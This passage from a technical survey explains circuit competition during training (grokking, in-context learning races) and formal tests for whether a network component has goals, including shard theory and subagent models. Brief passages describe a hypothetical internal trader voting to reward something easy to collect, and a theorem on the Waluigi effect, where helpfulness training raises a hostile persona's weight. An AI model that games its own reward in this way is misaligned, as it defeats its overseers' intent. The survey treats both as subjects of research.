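Other evidence comes from how the loss falls as models get wider. Using a toy model with strong superposition, Liu et al. (2025) predicted that the loss would be inversely proportional to width, an exponent of 1. Open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is a good match. However, Liu et al. treated whole tokens as features and measured overlap only in the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores. Shi and colleagues therefore consider the mechanism unproven for the rest of the network.

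Superposition may also matter less in some kinds of model. Yıldırım (2026) found that expanding the set of candidate features barely changed performance in a transformer that forecasts time series, and concluded that the model didn't need superposition to be competitive.

Even if the features in a trained model do share dimensions, the connections between them can be misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections created by this overlap in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole. A negative connection between two features might look like rivalry when it comes partly from the angle between their directions.

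Elhage and colleagues also predicted from their 2022 toy models that there would be less superposition in a mixture of experts, where extra neurons add little computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, and the experts that Lasy and colleagues examined served features from many subjects.

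## Circuits that displace one another during training

Features share dimensions at the same time, whereas circuits can replace one another over the course of training, as one set of weights strengthens and another shrinks. The best-studied case is *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data.

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in small networks learning tasks such as *modular addition*, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The experimenters hold back some of the 12,769 possible pairs for testing. The network soon gets every training pair right, but its test accuracy stays low. Much later, with no new data, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%.

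### A sparse subnetwork and a dense one

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons. To find out which ones mattered, the researchers removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, as long as the predictions stayed the same.

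The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude at grokking, to six in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three signs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of the five runs reached it.

Until shortly before the transition, the neurons in the final subnetwork had weights of about average size. Then their weights grew rapidly while those of the other neurons slowly decayed. Some of this pattern follows from the method, which picks the neurons that end up with the largest weights. The timing of the growth and the tiny number of neurons in the subnetwork are better evidence that a sparse circuit replaced a dense one.

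The earlier circuit is only roughly a memoriser. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, it answered some unseen pairs correctly before grokking. The share it got right matched the share it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer, so it had already learned that order doesn't matter.

### Why weight decay favours one circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the takeover to *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. In their account, grokking happens when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn.

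A small example shows how the takeover works. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one leads by m + g logits on the training data. The memorising circuit supplies m and the general circuit supplies g. Each unit of lead costs 0.02 in weight decay if it comes from the memorising circuit and 0.01 if it comes from the general one:

loss = log(1 + e^−(m + g)) + 0.02m + 0.01g

1. The memorising circuit forms first. It grows until m is 3.9, where a little more lead would reduce the prediction error at a rate of 0.02, exactly its cost.
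2. At that point, lead from the general circuit brings the same benefit of 0.02 but costs only 0.01, so training strengthens that circuit.
3. As g grows, the total lead passes 3.9 and the benefit of further lead drops below 0.02. Weight decay now shrinks the memorising circuit.
4. Training ends with g at 4.6 and m at 0.

The two circuits affect each other only through the error that the whole network still makes. Each circuit's growth depends on that error and on the penalty on its own weights.

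The less efficient circuit does not always disappear. In the example, each circuit's weight penalty is proportional to its output, as in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, where multiplying every weight by √2 doubles both the output and the sum of squared weights. If the penalties were 0.02m² and 0.01g² instead, the mix with the lowest total penalty would keep both circuits, with g twice as large as m. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in their own similar model.

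They also simulated that model. With all the conditions in place, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell immediately.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store one more answer for every extra training example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer, so its weights can stay as they are.

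Suppose memorising carries a penalty of 0.00001 per unit of lead for each example, and the general circuit carries a penalty of 0.01 for any number of examples. With 2,000 examples, the penalty for memorising is 0.02, as above. With 500 it is 0.005, which is lower than the general circuit's. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*.

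To check this, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough to produce almost purely general circuits. The networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to produce a given logit as the dataset grew, while the others needed weights of about the same size, although the results varied a lot between runs.

The theory also led them to look for two effects that nobody had reported:

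- *Ungrokking.* They trained a network on all the pairs until it generalised perfectly, then continued on a small subset. Below a certain size of subset, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero, although the network had seen no new examples. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. This fits the theory, since doubling weight decay doubles both circuits' costs and leaves the same one cheaper.
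- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, the circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, and one of them settled at 83% test accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it.

Successful predictions of this kind are unusual in this field, and the prediction of ungrokking is the stronger of the two. Stronger weight decay shortens the time grokking takes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to 297 runs, and under that formula doubling weight decay cuts the time to about 64%.

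The main weakness of the efficiency account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is also biased towards efficient circuits, though more weakly. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) argues that weight decay drives a later compression of the network rather than generalisation. Its evidence is that switching weight decay off after grokking lowered accuracy by only 0.009. But that test began after the general circuit had formed, so it can't show what helped the circuit take over. Different networks may also grok through different mechanisms, as the surveys cited in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) emphasise.

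### Rival strategies with shared parts

The worked example gives each circuit its own weights, but real circuits can overlap, and one strategy can then help a rival form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of why *in-context learning*, the use of information in the prompt to solve a task, can appear during training and later fade.

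Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with attention heads but no MLPs, on short sequences. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the network to label. The third character is always of the same kind as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 kinds keeps one label throughout training. The network can therefore find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it can remember the label for that kind of character and choose it from the two in the sequence. The researchers call the second strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

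To tell in-context learning apart from the rival strategy, researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while the rival strategy gives the label remembered from training. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance shifted toward the rival. In the end, the network always gave the remembered label.

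Most of the second layer stayed the same during this change, because its heads attend to the right label and copy it to the output under either strategy. The first layer's heads switched from attending to the previous token, which let the network match each label to its character, to attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, it behaved as before and still shifted from one strategy to the other. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the shift stopped.

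The shared second layer also explains why the losing strategy appears. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, where only in-context learning works, and its learning stalled for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training with the rival strategy. They then tried second layers from a network that had seen only data suited to the rival strategy. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones didn't.

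### A minimal model of the two strategies

Singh and colleagues reproduce this pattern with four vectors, a, b, c and d. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the rival needs d, b and c. If we replace each vector with a single number whose correct value is 1, their loss becomes:

loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α × a²d²

The first bracket is the error of in-context learning plus a small handicap, μ. The second is the rival's error. Because the loss multiplies them, a network needs only one strategy to do well. The last term penalises having both a and d. With α at 0.1, the loss is:

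| What the network has learned | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all four numbers are 0) | 1.1 | 1 |
| In-context learning only (d = 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| The rival only (a = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the full model, *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so *d* takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore forms first and removes most of the loss. As *d* develops, the last term pushes *a* back towards 0, and the rival removes the remaining 0.1 of the loss.

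In the model, learning one strategy also helps the network learn the other. When a is close to 0, its gradient is proportional to b × c. If learning the rival strategy has raised b and c from 0.1 to 1, b × c is a hundred times larger.

The researchers assumed the competition, adding the last term to the model by hand. That term represents how the first-layer heads ended up serving one strategy or the other, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't serve both. The handicap, μ, is more informative because it suggested an experiment. If μ were 0, in-context learning would be as good as its rival in the long run, and because it forms first, it should stay.

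In the original data, the match is a different drawing of the same character, which makes matching harder. When Singh and colleagues replaced it with the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted in the small network. In a 12-layer version, it showed no sign of fading by the end of training, though it had only partly faded there with the original data.

Grokking may sometimes extend an existing circuit rather than replace it with a second one. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to train transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. The networks then had to combine two facts, for example to find the birth year of someone's wife. For facts that the network had often seen in combinations, the path through the intermediate person (here, the wife) formed early. Grokking gradually brought the remaining facts into that path. With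 more combined examples in the data, the network reached the same solution without the long delay.

### Races between growth rates

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) measured how fast each circuit forms. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences in which each item was one of ten states. Each sequence followed a fixed table of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. The number of different tables in the training data, K, ranged from a few to thousands.

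A network can generalise by looking back through the sequence and counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Or it can memorise all K tables, work out which one produced the sequence and look up the answer. Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs. Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of the four.

Every network began with the crude form of counting. Networks trained with K below about 94 then memorised the tables, while those trained with K above 94 formed the full counting circuit first. The threshold was sharp: of 64 networks trained at K = 94 from different random starts, almost all either formed the counting circuit early or still hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

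Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. Memorising takes longer when there are more tables, while the counting circuit takes about the same time whatever K is. To show why an early lead matters so much, they describe the network's prediction as a weighted average:

prediction = θ × first circuit's prediction + (1 − θ) × second circuit's prediction

The feedback is the same as between experts. The circuit that predicts better gains weight and therefore receives a larger share of the gradient. Once the first circuit's weight θ is 0.9, the second gets a tenth of the gradient it would get alone, so the first can displace it even if the second would eventually have predicted better.

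They tested this explanation by changing how fast the circuits learned. Slowing only the counting circuit's learning, without changing what the network computes, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each table, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

Between K = 94 and a second threshold near 7,000, the counting circuit forms first, but memorisation eventually replaces it because recalling the exact tables gives a lower training loss. This is the reverse of grokking. Above the second threshold, the network can't store the tables well enough for memorisation to give the lower loss. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how the delay before replacement grows with K, and another method gives about 5,000. The full forms of both circuits begin with the same step, in which the first layer attends to the previous state, so here too the competing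 circuits share a component.

### How model size changes the race

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the efficiency account to models of different sizes. On modular addition, a model with 64 dimensions needed about 3,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly, while one with 32 needed about 4,000. When they added a second task that required pure memorisation, the model had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised on the first task, which suggests that the two tasks were competing for limited capacity.

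Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied the model size at which grokking begins. They found that transformers with enough capacity to memorise all the training answers often generalised straight away instead of grokking. They estimated that their transformers store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the answers for modular division with p = 113 and half the pairs used for training takes about 55,000 parameters.

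They therefore measured two times for each model size. The *memorisation time* is the number of passes through the data that a model needs to fit random labels on a dataset the same size as the real training set. The *generalisation time* is the number of passes it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. Both times fall as models grow, but memorisation time falls faster at first. Small models generalise before they could have memorised the data, so there is no delay. Grokking should begin at the model size where the two times cross.

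Across ten primes, the crossing points almost perfectly predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988. But grokking began at sizes about 32% below the crossing points. One possible reason is that the generalisation time comes from runs in which the network may also be memorising, so it doesn't measure generalisation alone.

The fitted curves also predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. But Song and Ye found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, though not at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction was right about the trend but put the boundary somewhat too low, which is a respectable result for curves fitted to primes no larger than 139.

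### Selection without strategy

Circuits in these studies compete by growing at different rates under one shared loss and a penalty on weights. This is closer to natural selection than to bidding, and some researchers make that comparison explicitly. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks that solve modular addition by placing the numbers around circles. There are many possible circles, which differ in how far apart they place neighbouring numbers. The random starting weights contain traces of all of them, but usually only three to five survive training.

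A circle was more likely to survive if it started out strong or grew quickly at first. These two measurements, taken in the first few steps, separated the circles that survived from those that didn't with 83.8% accuracy. More circles survived when the network had more dimensions. The surviving circles also depended on each other, since a network reduced to one circle couldn't do the task, while a network with three circles had almost no error. Ding and colleagues first tried to model the circles with the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, but simpler linear equations worked better.

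The comparison with selection has limits too. Circuits don't copy themselves, unlike the successful traders in Economy of Minds. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also proves, for a simplified network, that starting values alone can determine which pattern wins within a neuron. The pattern that starts largest and best aligned with the neuron's output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest.

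Which neurons survive also depends on the training method. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large compared with the other terms in its update, such as weight decay. When they rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same length, the number of neurons effectively in use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and the network still learned the same method of addition. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The small circuits that usually survive are therefore partly a product of the optimiser, and a general solution doesn't have to be sparse.

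None of these results requires a circuit to respond strategically. Singh and colleagues borrow the word "coopetition" from game theory, where it describes firms such as the early Hollywood studios, which competed for audiences but cooperated on industry standards because they expected to gain. The rival strategy in the transformer supplied a useful second layer to in-context learning simply because both computations use the same weights.

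In the worked example, a strategic memorising circuit, one that gained from its own survival, could grow past 3.9 to a lead of 5. Any further lead would then bring a benefit of only 0.007, less than the general circuit's cost of 0.01, so the general circuit would never start to grow. Established firms sometimes expand in this way to keep new competitors out. But the extra growth would raise the shared loss from 0.098 to 0.107, so gradient descent stops the memorising circuit at 3.9, which leaves room for the general circuit to replace it.

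## Tests for whether a component has aims of its own

Treating the memorising circuit as a strategist led to a wrong prediction. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ascribing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict what that thing does. Taking what he calls the *intentional stance* means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting it from what the system is made of and the laws its parts obey.

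*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explanations by goal with explanations by mechanism for a stone, a thermostat and the Go program AlphaGo. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Describing the mechanism of the network that picks AlphaGo's moves requires a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

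Three groups of researchers have turned Dennett's idea into formal tests, which can disagree about the same system.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

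If the ice gets worse and the mouse moves in the direction it chose only a quarter of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, even if it blocks the water well.

The full procedure finds agents without knowing in advance where they are:

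1. List the variables (here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese). Each has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets it. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see which mechanism responds.
3. Repeat each change with some effects cut off. A responding variable is a decision if its mechanism stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything. The variable whose mechanism changed is a goal if the response continues even when that variable affects nothing further.
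4. Assign decisions and goals that are linked in this way to the same agent.

The third step is to separate ends from means. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is just a means to that end.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under several assumptions, including that every agent always makes its best choice and that different agents have different goals.

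Whether a system counts as an agent under this test depends on how much time it has to adapt. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a trained policy with frozen weights as an agent, but do count the process that trains it.

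### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues' test needs only a record of behaviour. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, then compared two explanations of its path. A *device* picks each move from its last move and the kind of square ahead of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An *agent* has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. Both explanations start out equally likely, and Bayes' rule gives:

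probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed moves if the triangle is an agent, averaged over its possible goals, and D is the probability of those moves if the triangle is a device, averaged over its possible rules. The table shows the negative logarithm of each, so the explanation with the lower number is the better one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
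| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changing balloons midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Changing balloons midway, if they may not | 64.5 | 92.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 means an agent is roughly 940 times as likely as a device. Even the roundabout route looks like an agent's, because few simple rules would lead to that balloon.

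The last two rows describe the same path, but which explanation is better depends on the goals the analyst allows. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that when a system has only one simple choice to make, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of the choice itself.

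### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a decision and a possible goal. Here the decision is which way to go, and the goal is worth 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
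2. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Pick the behaviour from this set that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and calculate the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives them. The best one goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which gives 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
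4. Subtract the result for random guessing, log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because always avoiding the cheese is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system that can't affect a goal always scores 0 for it.

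Easy goals provide less evidence that a policy has aims. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered a longer stretch. When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, rather than using the actual goal, the scores were about 34 and 35. The policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than its actual goal did.

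They raise several objections to Kenton and colleagues' test. It doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same mouse counts as an agent when the diagram shows the mechanisms separately but not when it leaves them out. It also gives a yes-or-no answer to what they see as a matter of degree, and it's hard to run in practice. But they concede that their own score covers only the conditions in which they observed the system. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if they differ in one early move that takes them to different places. Changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help.

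The score also depends heavily on the choice of goal. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its goal is defined as doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply the measure to neural networks by looking for goals defined over a network's internal vectors. The agent would still be the whole network, and its components would only supply candidate goals.

### Four components under the tests

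Kenton and colleagues themselves analyse a critic and an actor. The other answers in this table come from applying their definition to components described earlier.

| Component | Adapts with frozen weights? | Adapts during training? | What the adaptation improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | No | Yes | The shared loss |
| Router | No | Yes | The shared loss |
| Module in the cloned Vickrey society | No | Yes | Its own utility |
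| Critic beside an actor | No | Yes | The accuracy of its own predictions |

All four rows have the same answers in the middle columns but differ in the last, so a component can be part of an adapting system without having an aim of its own.

If an engineer reverses the sign of an attention head's output, the output harms the predictions it used to help. In a frozen network, the head keeps computing the same thing. If training resumes, gradient descent changes the head's matrices until its output helps again. Gradient descent does this for every head, using the same loss.

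Kenton and colleagues' procedure would probably treat all the heads as one agent. When they applied it to a human and a robot with a shared goal, it merged the two. They consider this a mistake and hope to correct it, so the procedure can't determine whether the heads are one agent or many with a common goal, but in either case no head would have a private payoff.

The other tests can give a different result for a frozen head. Suppose a head attends to one of four positions at a time, and 70% of the time it attends to the only one that helps the prediction. The best model of its behaviour gives that position a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The head's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is about 0.45 out of a possible 1.39, even though the head can't adapt to anything. In Orseau and colleagues' test, a head that always attends to the previous token is better explained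 as a device, because that rule is short and exact. A head with no simple rule could look more like an agent, as AlphaGo's network does.

Gradient descent adapts a router's matrix as it does a head's. DeepSeek's balancing rule is more like the thermostat. If an engineer changed the layer to subtract the biases instead of adding them, the rule would still raise the biases of underloaded experts, which would then receive even fewer tokens.

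The bidding networks in the cloned Vickrey society pass the first test during training, with each module's own utility as the goal. Yet a successfully trained module can score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Suppose an action earns 0.8, and the module and its clone have both learned to bid 0.8. The module earns 0.8 and pays 0.8 if it raises its bid, and earns and pays nothing if it lowers it. Its utility is 0 either way, so knowing its goal doesn't help predict what it will bid.

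The first test still detects the goal. If the action's reward rises to 0.9 and the clone keeps bidding 0.8, winning is worth 0.1, so training raises the module's bid. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals, as it clearly does here.

In *actor-critic* learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those predictions to pick one. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 for going left and 0.4 for going right, the actor goes left, and the reward is 0.5. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, 0.7, and the critic's payoff is minus its squared error, −0.04. If the critic had predicted 0.9 for going left, the actor's payoff would have risen to 0.9 and the critic's would have fallen to −0.16.

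The actor and the critic have private payoffs that can conflict, and the procedure identifies them as two agents. The critic responds to changes in how actions affect the world. With the critic held fixed, the actor responds only to changes in how its payoff depends on the critic's predictions. A diagram that leaves out those predictions shows a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate, so the number of agents depends partly on how much detail the diagram includes.

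### Shards that bid for plans

The head, the router and the critic have the jobs their designers gave them. Some theorists propose that training can also produce parts with aims that nobody designed. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes how this might happen in people. Pope and Turner treat values as influences that affect decisions in particular contexts, and call these influences *shards*. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend. Over time this builds a shard that favours friendship.

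In a summary of shard theory, LawrenceC describes shards as making "bids" to a planner. If recalling the taste of juice has often led a baby's planner to choose plans that ended in juice, reinforcement shapes the juice shard to bring up that memory at useful moments. But if the shard has never drawn attention to a juice pouch, it is no more likely to do that than anything else, even if doing so would work better.

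A shard's bid is quite different from Ruth's in the lamp auction. Ruth could work out what to bid in an auction she had never seen, while a shard by default does no planning or search of its own. A shard also makes no payment. The theory holds that shards are not homunculi, or little people inside the head, and tentatively that even the most advanced shards share a model of the world with the rest of the mind.

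One critic has objected that shard theory makes no predictions beyond those that follow from the idea of a learned value function. AlphaGo already has a network that estimates how good a position is, and such networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts, so calling those responses shards doesn't change what to expect from them.

The theory has more content if it includes the claim that training produces fairly separate circuits, each making certain actions more likely. A network could instead use one tightly connected circuit for everything, or first classify its situation and then evaluate only one action. Researchers can look for these differences. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share many attention heads and MLPs, which is some evidence against separate circuits, although they studied language models rather than networks trained mainly by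 reinforcement learning.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner proposed and supervised. The network they studied, which was trained to solve mazes, pursued several goals depending on the context. Eleven of its internal channels tracked where the cheese was, and changing a single activation could redirect the network towards a different goal.

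This supports goals that depend on context, which a learned value function could also produce. It is weaker evidence for separate bidders. Mini and colleagues describe the goals as redundant and distributed, so there is no single component to treat as the bidder for cheese. The network could also use information from a channel that tracks the cheese for any goal involving the cheese.

### Pressures that might produce subagents

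*Subagents* are a stronger version of the same idea, because they act on consistent preferences of their own and may also plan. The post *Selection processes for subagents* suggests five pressures that might lead training or evolution to produce them:

- *Speed.* An animal that meets a predator may not know until the last moment whether to fight or flee. It could save time by having separate parts prepare both plans at once.
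- *Simplicity.* Several small circuits, one per goal, may be easier for training to find than one large circuit that handles every goal.
- *Predicting other agents.* A system that has to predict a group of people might do it by simulating each of them, and those simulations might then start to influence its own decisions.
- *Changing goals.* If the need to find food is constant and the need to avoid predators comes and goes, separate systems may be easier to learn. Damage to one would also leave the other working.
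- *Useful opposition.* Systems that check or attack each other's work can perform better, as a critic improves an actor.

The post describes these hypotheses as rough thoughts. It reports no experiments but proposes two. To test the effect of speed, a researcher could withhold a crucial piece of information until a network's last layer, then check whether the earlier layers had computed a separate plan for each possibility. To test the effect of simplicity, a researcher could train networks of increasing depth on a task that several small circuits can solve approximately, then check whether the deeper networks are more modular.

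A reader of the post suggested a task for the second experiment. The network receives two equal-sized groups of random numbers and has to find the median of them all. If one group's numbers are all lower than the other's, the network can find the highest number in the lower group and the lowest in the higher group, then take the midpoint. As the groups' averages move closer together, the network has to compare more numbers across the two groups. The researcher could therefore adjust how easily the task splits into parts by changing the gap between the averages.

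Even if these experiments produced modules, the modules wouldn't necessarily be subagents. The transformers that learned both to copy a label from the sequence and to recall it from training didn't need preferences for either strategy. A module's separate plan for fleeing could likewise be a fixed set of responses. We would need something like Kenton and colleagues' test to show that the module would change its plan if fleeing had different effects.

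### An agent made of traders

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, has sketched an ideal rational agent as a society of internal traders. They take part in three institutions:

- In a *prediction market*, traders earn money by correctly predicting what the agent will see or hear.
- In an *action auction*, they bid to control the agent's actions for a set number of steps, and earn money if those actions bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value.
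- In a *value election*, they spend money on votes about what the agent should reward and value.

Traders also pay for the computation they use. Two traders that do similar calculations can save money by merging, although Ngo doesn't yet know how merging would work.

The design resembles the Hayek machine, except that the traders also decide what counts as a reward, so a rich trader could vote to reward something easy and keep collecting the reward. Ngo replies that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid up the price of acting. The rich trader would then need to reward something that only it could do, and extra votes could have less and less effect. Another objection is that a trader paid for accurate predictions might cause chaos that only it could predict.

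Ngo calls the model messy and presents it as a toy. No experimental evidence supports it, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would produce such traders in an ordinary network.

### Splitting a model into subagents on paper

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) defines a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next words. A model combines its subagents by raising each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and rescaling the results to add up to one. A network does the same when it adds up several sets of scores and applies a softmax, so the paper's theory fits many ordinary networks.

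Being able to split a network's output distribution into subagents is no evidence that the network contains them. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into as many different subagents as one likes. The same distribution can also be split in more than one way. Suppose one subagent gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and both have a weight of ½. For each word the weighted product is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. Subagents with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1 and 0.9, also combine to give 0.5 for each word.

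The theory also gives each subagent a payoff, the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes. In the first example, each subagent averages −0.50 if the outcomes follow its own distribution and −0.92 if they follow the combined one, so both lose by joining. Lee and colleagues prove that when two different subagents combine and there are only two possible outcomes, one can gain only if the other loses. With three or more outcomes, every subagent in a group can gain.

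They chose this payoff because language models are trained to give high log-probabilities to real text. But ordinary training never calculates a subagent's payoff or the credit shares in Chakrabarti and Balachundar's game.

One theorem concerns the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a model to be helpful can make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. Suppose one subagent is helpful, another is hostile, and a third, neutral one gives both words a probability of 0.5. Each has a weight of 1/3. If the helpful subagent's weight rises by 0.1 and the model's output stays the same, the hostile one's weight must also rise by 0.1 and the neutral one's must fall by 0.2. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the output may change slightly.

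The hostile weight rises here because the output has to stay the same, and the result doesn't depend on the subagents wanting influence. If the output could become more helpful, the increase wouldn't be necessary. Lee and colleagues also say their subagents need not match any circuit or persona that researchers could identify in a trained model.

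## Whether truthful-bidding guarantees hold for components without preferences

A second-price auction gives bidders a good reason to bid exactly what an item is worth to them. At least one designer has claimed the same guarantee for neural network experts that bid for data. But a component can take part in an auction without satisfying any of the assumptions about bidders that the guarantee depends on.

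### Premises of the second-price theorem

The proof for Ruth used five premises:

1. *Her valuation exists before the auction.* *Online learning in repeated auctions* (2015) states the theorem for a bidder who knows her valuation, then studies one who learns what an item is worth only by winning it. Suppose she thinks an item is worth 0.4 when it is really worth 0.8, and her rival always bids 0.5. An honest bid of 0.4 loses every time, so she never discovers her mistake.
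2. *She minds paying.* Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, shows that if the winner pays nothing, every bidder gains by exaggerating. Omar might bid 1,000 for a lamp worth 7 to him.
3. *She can choose her bid.* The proof compares her true bid with other bids she could have made.
4. *She chooses what is best for her.* If Ruth bid at random, the theorem would tell us what she ought to bid but not what she will bid.
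5. *Winning doesn't change her later valuations.* A builder who learns on the job might bid below cost for a first contract, because the experience would make later contracts cheaper for her.

The table applies these premises to components whose bids come from a fixed formula, components trained on the shared loss, and components trained on their own payoffs.

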